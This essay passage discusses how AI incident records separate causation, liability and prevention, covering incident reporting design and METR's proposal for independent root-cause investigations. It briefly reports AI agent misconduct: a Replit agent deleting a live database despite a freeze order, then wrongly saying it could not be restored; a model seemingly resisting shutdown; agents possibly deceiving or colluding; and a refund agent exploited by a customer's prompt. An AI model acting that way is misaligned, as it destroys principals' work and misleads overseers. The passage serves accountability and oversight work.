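Many people will object to multi-label records because, if a record lists six contributing factors, everyone responsible for one of them can point to the other five. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Richards and colleagues add that some contributors can hide others. The public debate they studied concentrated on the perpetrators of deepfakes and overlooked the part played by social networks, which let people share deepfakes under false names and so conceal who made them.

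The best reply is that a record of causes doesn't divide up blame. Causal contribution, legal liability and power to prevent a harm are three separate judgements, and in the refund-agent incident they come out differently for almost everyone:

| Party | Contributed to the loss? | Legally liable for it? | Could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Yes | Yes, for fraud | Yes |
| Retailer | Yes | To nobody else, since it lost its own money | Yes, with one setting |
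| Model's developer | Yes, if the weakness came from its training | Depends on the contract and local law | Perhaps |
| Rival | Yes, through the retailer's reaction | No | Only by not competing |

Anyone who read the factor list as a division of blame would misjudge both the rival and the retailer. The rival contributed to the loss but did nothing wrong, and the retailer owes nobody compensation even though it could have prevented nearly all of the loss. Adding a factor also doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. The customer committed the same fraud whether or not there was a cap, and courts, as noted earlier, commonly hold each wrongdoer fully liable for a harm that several people caused.

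This reply works in principle, but it depends on readers keeping the judgements apart, and companies have an incentive to blur them. A firm can describe a harm as an unlucky combination of events and imply that nobody could have stopped it. A record should make that harder by stating, beside each factor, who could have acted and what they could have done. It should name a role, such as "the manager who approved the launch", because nobody is held responsible if the record lists only "organisational factors".

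A more practical reason to keep the judgements apart comes from Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the US. They concluded that systems rarely support both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People won't volunteer information to a regulator that might fine them for it. This matters especially for compound harms, since the staff who know that a launch was hurried are often the ones who skipped the checks. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers may need separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning and a public one that can lead to audits. The drawback is that a victim might have to prove in court what the staff had already explained in confidence.

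### When the user gets all the blame

A short list of causes can protect a company as well as a long one. When companies in Richards and colleagues' sample commented indirectly, for example in answer to a journalist, they often blamed a user or another firm. After a system for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could tailor it to their own practice. That may well be true, and the hospital's settings may have contributed to the errors, but it doesn't explain why the advertised figures were so far from what the hospital saw.

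Misuse makes it easier to leave out other causes, because the user did do something wrong. If the retailer reports only "fraud by a customer", the report is accurate, but the cap field can stay blank and another customer may try the same prompt.

This defence seems weaker when similar incidents recur. Richards and colleagues note that people usually blame the human operator when a partly automated car crashes. But after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, the third reported crash of this kind into an emergency vehicle, journalists asked why Tesla was allowed to offer the system. A careless driver can be at fault for one crash, but three similar crashes suggest another cause. Whenever coders name a user as the primary cause, even after a single incident, they should also record what made it possible for one person to do so much harm, even if the entry is "not investigated".

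### METR's case for independent investigations

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own part in a harm, so it matters who else can see it. METR, the evaluator that examined the Hugging Face intrusion, published a proposal for this on 28 July 2026, listed among its *Updates*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would keep a systematic log of incidents in which AI agents act against people's intentions, and would investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in a May 2026 report based on material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

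An investigation would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. It would then look for root causes, such as training runs that had rewarded the behaviour, and check whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with them.

The argument for going this far is that an agent's actions don't show why it acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses a case in which a model appeared to resist being shut down because its instructions didn't make clear whether it should finish some maths problems first. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. A coder who saw only the original run would record a malfunction and probably suspect the training. After the second run, the coder could add unclear instructions as a contributing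 factor, and these are much easier to fix than training.

Few investigations of this kind exist. AI Investigations keeps case files on public incidents in *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, and by June 2026 it had found no published formal investigation of any of them. One file covers a 2025 incident in which an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database despite an explicit order to freeze changes, then wrongly stated that nobody could restore the data.

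METR's list of what investigators would need shows why access is the main obstacle. Investigators would have to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also run ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests quicker, narrower investigations to establish the basic facts first. Its own work on Hugging Face was a narrow investigation.

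At present, access also depends on the company's consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face incident, and that, as far as they know, everyone who examined it did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside specialists such as METR. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the public knows about such incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is a little too strong for this case, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, but it is fair for incidents that never leave a company's own computers.

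Voluntary access has improved. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October 2026. Anthropic can't veto what the researchers publish, though it can require narrow redactions. But a company that grants access can usually withdraw it, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

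Confidentiality will remain a problem even for a body with legal powers. Training data and internal tools are trade secrets, transcripts can contain users' private data, and a full account of an attack may help the next attacker. A redaction statement partly solves this. METR's Hugging Face report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This lets readers tell whether a gap affects the findings, although they still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

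METR's proposal also has a gap when applied to compound harms. Its questions are mostly about the agents, their training and the conditions they ran in, so an investigator could answer all of them without learning why managers chose a particular launch date. Interviews might reveal this, but investigators would also need managers' internal plans and messages, which companies may guard even more closely than transcripts. If an agreement puts this material out of scope, coders should enter "not investigated" for competitive pressure and note who set the scope.
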